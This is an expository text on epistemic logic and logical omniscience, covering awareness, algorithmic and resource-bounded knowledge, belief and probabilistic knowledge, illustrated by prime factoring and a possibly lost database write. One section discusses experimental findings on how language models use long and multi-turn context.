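Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) proposed that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Schipper's *Awareness* (2014) sets out the formal version, in which every agent has an *awareness set* of formulas in each state. Agent a has *explicit knowledge* of φ if K_a φ is true and φ is in a's awareness set. If a's awareness set does not contain *nine*, a has the information that determines *nine* but does not explicitly know it.

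Closure now fails, because agent a can be aware of φ and of φ → ψ without being aware of ψ. The introspection laws also fail, because a may be unaware of the formula K_a φ. The truth law still holds, because explicitly knowing φ implies K_a φ. Halpern and Pucella prove in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that the truth law and propositional logic are enough to derive every law of explicit knowledge if K obeys S5.

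With so few laws, the logic supports little reasoning. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as balancing idealization against the agents' logical abilities. The modeller also has to justify the awareness set. If she leaves out *nine* because she has already decided that a cannot factor n, she has assumed that result rather than derived it from the model.

Economists usually add the restriction that an agent is aware of a formula exactly if it is aware of every basic fact in it. This restores closure, because an agent that is aware of φ → ψ is then aware of every basic fact in ψ, and so of ψ. The restricted version describes an agent that lacks a concept, such as a database agent that has never considered that a connection could drop its request. After "accepted", standard logic implies that the agent knows that it does not know whether the write was lost. If it is unaware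 of *lost*, it does not explicitly know this, and so has no reason to check. The restriction does not help with the primes, because an agent that understands the question "does the smaller factor end in 9?" is aware of *nine*, and so still counts as explicitly knowing the answer.

Halpern and Pucella discuss a similar case, in which Alice does not know whether a certain number is prime. Intuitively, she considers two situations possible, one of which contradicts arithmetic. They therefore suggest allowing *impossible worlds*, in which the modeller may make any formulas true. If a considers it possible that the smaller factor of n ends in 3, because the model includes an impossible world where it does, then K_a nine is false for the usual reason that a cannot rule out an alternative. The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to include.

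### A procedure that answers

Halpern, Moses and Vardi divide an agent's local state into data and an algorithm. The algorithm takes a formula φ and the data, and it returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is different from φ being false. The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of φ, written Alg_a φ here, if the answer is "Yes". (Papers often write X_a φ, but X already stands for "next" here.)

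The local state includes the algorithm because it is not enough for a correct procedure to exist. Either "always answer Yes" or "always answer No" is right about *nine*, but agent a has no way to tell which to use.

For the primes, whether a has algorithmic knowledge depends on the formula. If p is the smaller factor and the formula is "p divides n", with p written out in full, a single division gives "Yes". So a has algorithmic knowledge that p divides n, although it could never have found p itself. The formula *nine* does not reveal p, so an agent that cannot factor n has to answer "?", while an agent that holds p as a secret key can answer "Yes". Halpern and colleagues note that the modeller can treat such a key either as data or as part of the algorithm.

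Without further conditions, algorithmic knowledge obeys no interesting laws. An algorithm may even answer "Yes" when φ is false, in which case Alg_a φ describes a mistaken belief. An algorithm is *sound* if it answers "Yes" only when K_a φ is true and "No" only when K_a φ is false. Then Alg_a φ implies K_a φ, so K is an upper bound on what the agent can compute. Soundness is easy to get, since an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound. The engineer also wants the algorithm to be *complete*, meaning it never answers "?", at least for the formulas and data her program will test.

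For the lost write, she already has such an algorithm, because the table of a's eight information sets gives the correct answer for K_a lost after every possible log. She can build this lookup into the program around the language model and show the model the result, so omniscience does little harm in a small finite model. A lookup table for *nine* would need an entry for every possible 617-digit product.

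### Limits on steps, evidence and skill

Halpern and colleagues assume that the algorithm finishes within one position of the run, so a longer calculation has to be spread over several positions. They treat as a special case the *step-logics* of Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, in which an agent makes one inference per position.

Suppose agent a looks for factors by dividing by 3, 5, 7 and so on, one division per position. If n is 1,022,117, which is 1,009 × 1,013, a finds the smaller factor at the 504th division. K_a nine is true as soon as a reads n, but Alg_a nine becomes true only at that division. For the 617-digit number, a needs more than 10³⁰⁰ divisions if both primes have about the same length. With unlimited time, F Alg_a nine would be true in both cases, but F≤D Alg_a nine is false for the large number with any realistic deadline D. Adding time therefore lets the logic express a difference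 between the two numbers that K alone cannot.

*Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* replaces the arbitrary algorithm with a set of deduction rules, so that an agent explicitly knows what it can derive. To model "feasible" knowledge, the modeller chooses rules whose derivations can be found efficiently, for example in polynomial time. Rules that amount to trial division do not qualify, because the number of divisions can grow exponentially with the number of digits.

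Other logics limit what an agent can observe. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) does this by specifying how much time, memory or energy it takes to obtain pieces of evidence. This would suit an agent that uses up resources each time it tries to read back its record. In the prime example, however, agent a has already made the only observation it needs, and only the reasoning still requires resources.

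*Epistemic Skills* (Liang and Wáng, 2025) gives each agent a set of skills. An agent can distinguish two worlds only if it has a skill that separates them, and it knows whatever is true in all the worlds it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Knowledge is therefore still closed under implication, and agent a still knows *nine*, because n has the same factors in every world.

Skills do help with the encrypted check. Suppose that only an agent with the secret key can distinguish an encrypted "found" from an encrypted "missing". Without the key, b cannot tell r1 from r2, so the secrecy requirement holds. If b acquires the key, the requirement fails. Liang and Wáng's language has an operator for adding skills, and model checking takes polynomial time as long as formulas do not quantify over all possible skill sets. But the modeller has assumed that b cannot break the encryption, so the result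 no longer covers an opponent with unlimited computing power.

### What language models do with their context

A language model that answers questions about its context is a knowledge algorithm of sorts. It takes a question and some data and returns an answer, though nothing guarantees that the answer is sound. Experiments can measure how often the model is wrong when the context determines the answer.

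The dependency tracker of He and colleagues raised five models' accuracy on a test that presents a stream of numbered facts, between 6,000 and 262,000 tokens long. Later facts replace 35% to 40% of the earlier ones, and the questions are about current values. A perfect reasoner with the whole stream would make no mistakes, but without the tracker one of the models got fewer than half of the simple questions right. With the tracker, each model read a prompt of only 97 to 174 tokens containing the currently valid facts.

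Not all the errors were failures to use information in the context. The longest full-context prompts had about 114,500 tokens, so part of the longest streams probably never reached the models. The retrieval system used for comparison passed on only 50 facts per question. The tracker also had an advantage in this version because it received the updates in structured form, but it still did better than retrieval when GPT-4o had to extract them from the raw text. In another test, the models had to re-evaluate a conclusion after each of seven edits to the premises. A model with 7 billion parameters overtook GPT-4o when only the smaller model had the tracker. All five models, including GPT-4o, are now old.

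Spreading information over a conversation also causes errors. In an experiment by Laban and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, with more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed 39% worse on average over several turns than in a single turn. They often kept to an early wrong assumption after later turns had contradicted it. In a study of real conversations by Shaikh and colleagues, also cited by He and colleagues, language models asked for clarification a third as often as human partners did. By negative introspection, an agent that does not know what its user wants knows that it does not know, but it may still not ask.

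Sometimes a model outputs the relevant fact and still fails to act on it, as in Su and colleagues' appointment experiment. An engineer therefore cannot infer from K_a lost that agent a will resend the write. She has to check G(K_a lost → F retry) against the program that controls the agent, or test the behaviour if a language model controls it.

Results about what an agent does *not* know are safer. If K_a stored is false, then no AI model, however capable, can deduce from the same context that the database holds the record. For the same reason, the proof that no detector can catch certain faults without false alarms remains valid, as does a secrecy result of the form G ¬K_b P secret, which holds even against a perfect reasoner. These results also apply to future AI models, provided that the formal model of the system is right and the agent receives no further information.

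A rule that an agent must know something before acting on it can still allow lucky guesses. Suppose that a may claim that the smaller factor of n ends in 9 only if it knows this, written G(claim → K_a nine). Once a has read n, K_a nine is true whenever *nine* is true, so a correct guess satisfies the rule even if a has calculated nothing. If the claim has to rest on a calculation, the engineer needs to replace K_a with Alg_a and use a sound algorithm.

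### Beliefs that can be wrong

K also cannot represent error or degrees of belief, because an agent either knows φ or does not, and whatever it knows is true. To describe mistakes, logicians use a belief operator B_a. One way to define it is to rank the runs by plausibility and count B_a φ as true if φ holds on the most plausible of the runs that agent a cannot rule out.

Suppose agent a considers runs with a successful write more plausible than runs with a lost one. At position 1, after "accepted", B_a stored is true on all four runs, although the write has been lost on r2 and r4. If the check then returns "missing", only r2 remains possible, and a believes that the write was lost. After a time-out on r4, a still wrongly believes that the record is stored.

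The truth law therefore fails. It is replaced by the weaker law that an agent never believes a contradiction, which holds because the agent always considers at least one situation possible. This change turns S5 into KD45. The two introspection laws still hold. Closure does too, which makes a believer as omniscient as a knower. After reading n, a believes *nine*.

Perfect recall no longer guarantees that a belief lasts. On r2, agent a believes at position 1 that the record is stored, but at position 2 it does not even believe that the record was ever stored. So the non-forgetting law, K_a φ → G K_a P φ, has no counterpart for belief. An alarm that sounds when B_a P fault is true may be a false alarm, and it may later stop.

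Some papers treat "knowledge" and "belief" as interchangeable. One is *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026), which uses temporal epistemic logic to specify how quickly networked agents recover from faults and misinformation. In its model, misinformation can make an agent's picture of the world inaccurate. A reader of such a paper should check whether the situations an agent considers possible always include the actual one, because if they do not, K_a φ does not guarantee that φ is true.

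### Degrees of belief

Adding probability to the logic lets it express degrees of confidence. The modeller assigns probabilities to the runs, and Pr_a(φ) is the probability that φ is true now, given everything a has observed. Suppose the connection loses 1% of writes, and the check times out for 10% of stored records and 50% of lost ones. After "accepted", Pr_a(stored) is 0.99. A time-out lowers it to about 0.95, "found" raises it to 1, and "missing" lowers it to 0. K_a stored is false both after "accepted" and after a time-out, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

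A designer might let the agent report success whenever Pr_a(stored) is at least 0.95. The table compares this threshold with knowledge and belief, for agents with synchronous perfect recall:

| Law | K_a φ | B_a φ | Pr_a(φ) ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ is true | yes | no | no |
| Never both φ and ¬φ | yes | yes | yes |
| Closure under implication | yes | yes | no |
| Whatever is true throughout the model | yes | yes | yes |
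| Introspection | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-forgetting | yes | no | no |

Closure fails because small doubts add up. If each of six independent writes has a 99% chance of success, agent a is 95.1% sure that the first five are stored and 99% sure that if the first five are stored, all six are, but only 94.1% sure that all six are stored, which is below the threshold.

An event can have probability 1 without the agent knowing, in the sense of K, that it will happen. Suppose agent a repeats its check until it gets an answer, and each attempt has an even chance of timing out. The probability that a eventually gets an answer is 1, but K_a F answered is false unless the engineer has excluded the run on which every attempt times out.

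Adding probabilities does not remove omniscience either. Once a has read n, Pr_a(nine) is 1, although a person in a's position might reasonably say "about one in four". Halpern and Pucella show that adding awareness does not change this, because logically equivalent formulas still have the same probability. Adding impossible worlds can change the probability, but it also allows the probabilities of φ and ¬φ to sum to more or less than 1.

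In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella instead study algorithms that make random choices. In their example, Alice uses Michael Rabin's method to test whether a number is prime. If the number is prime, the test always returns "Yes". If it is composite, the test returns "No" at least half the time, so the chance that a composite number passes 20 independent rounds is less than one in a million. Because a composite number can pass, the algorithm is not quite sound. A "Yes" is only evidence that the number is prime, and the probability that it is prime also depends on how probable that was before the test.

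The same applies to a language model's answers. Suppose a model reads logs and flags 98% of lost writes as lost, but also flags 2% of successful ones. If 1% of writes are lost, only about a third of the writes it flags are lost.

The secrecy requirement G ¬K_b lost only prevents b from being certain that the write was lost. Suppose the connection loses 10% of writes, and the check times out for 90% of lost records and 0.1% of stored ones. After a time-out, b can be 99% sure that the write was lost. The requirement still holds because run r3, in which the record is stored, remains possible. To prevent such a confident guess, the engineer can require G(Pr_b(lost) < 0.9), but she then needs reliable estimates of how often each run occurs.
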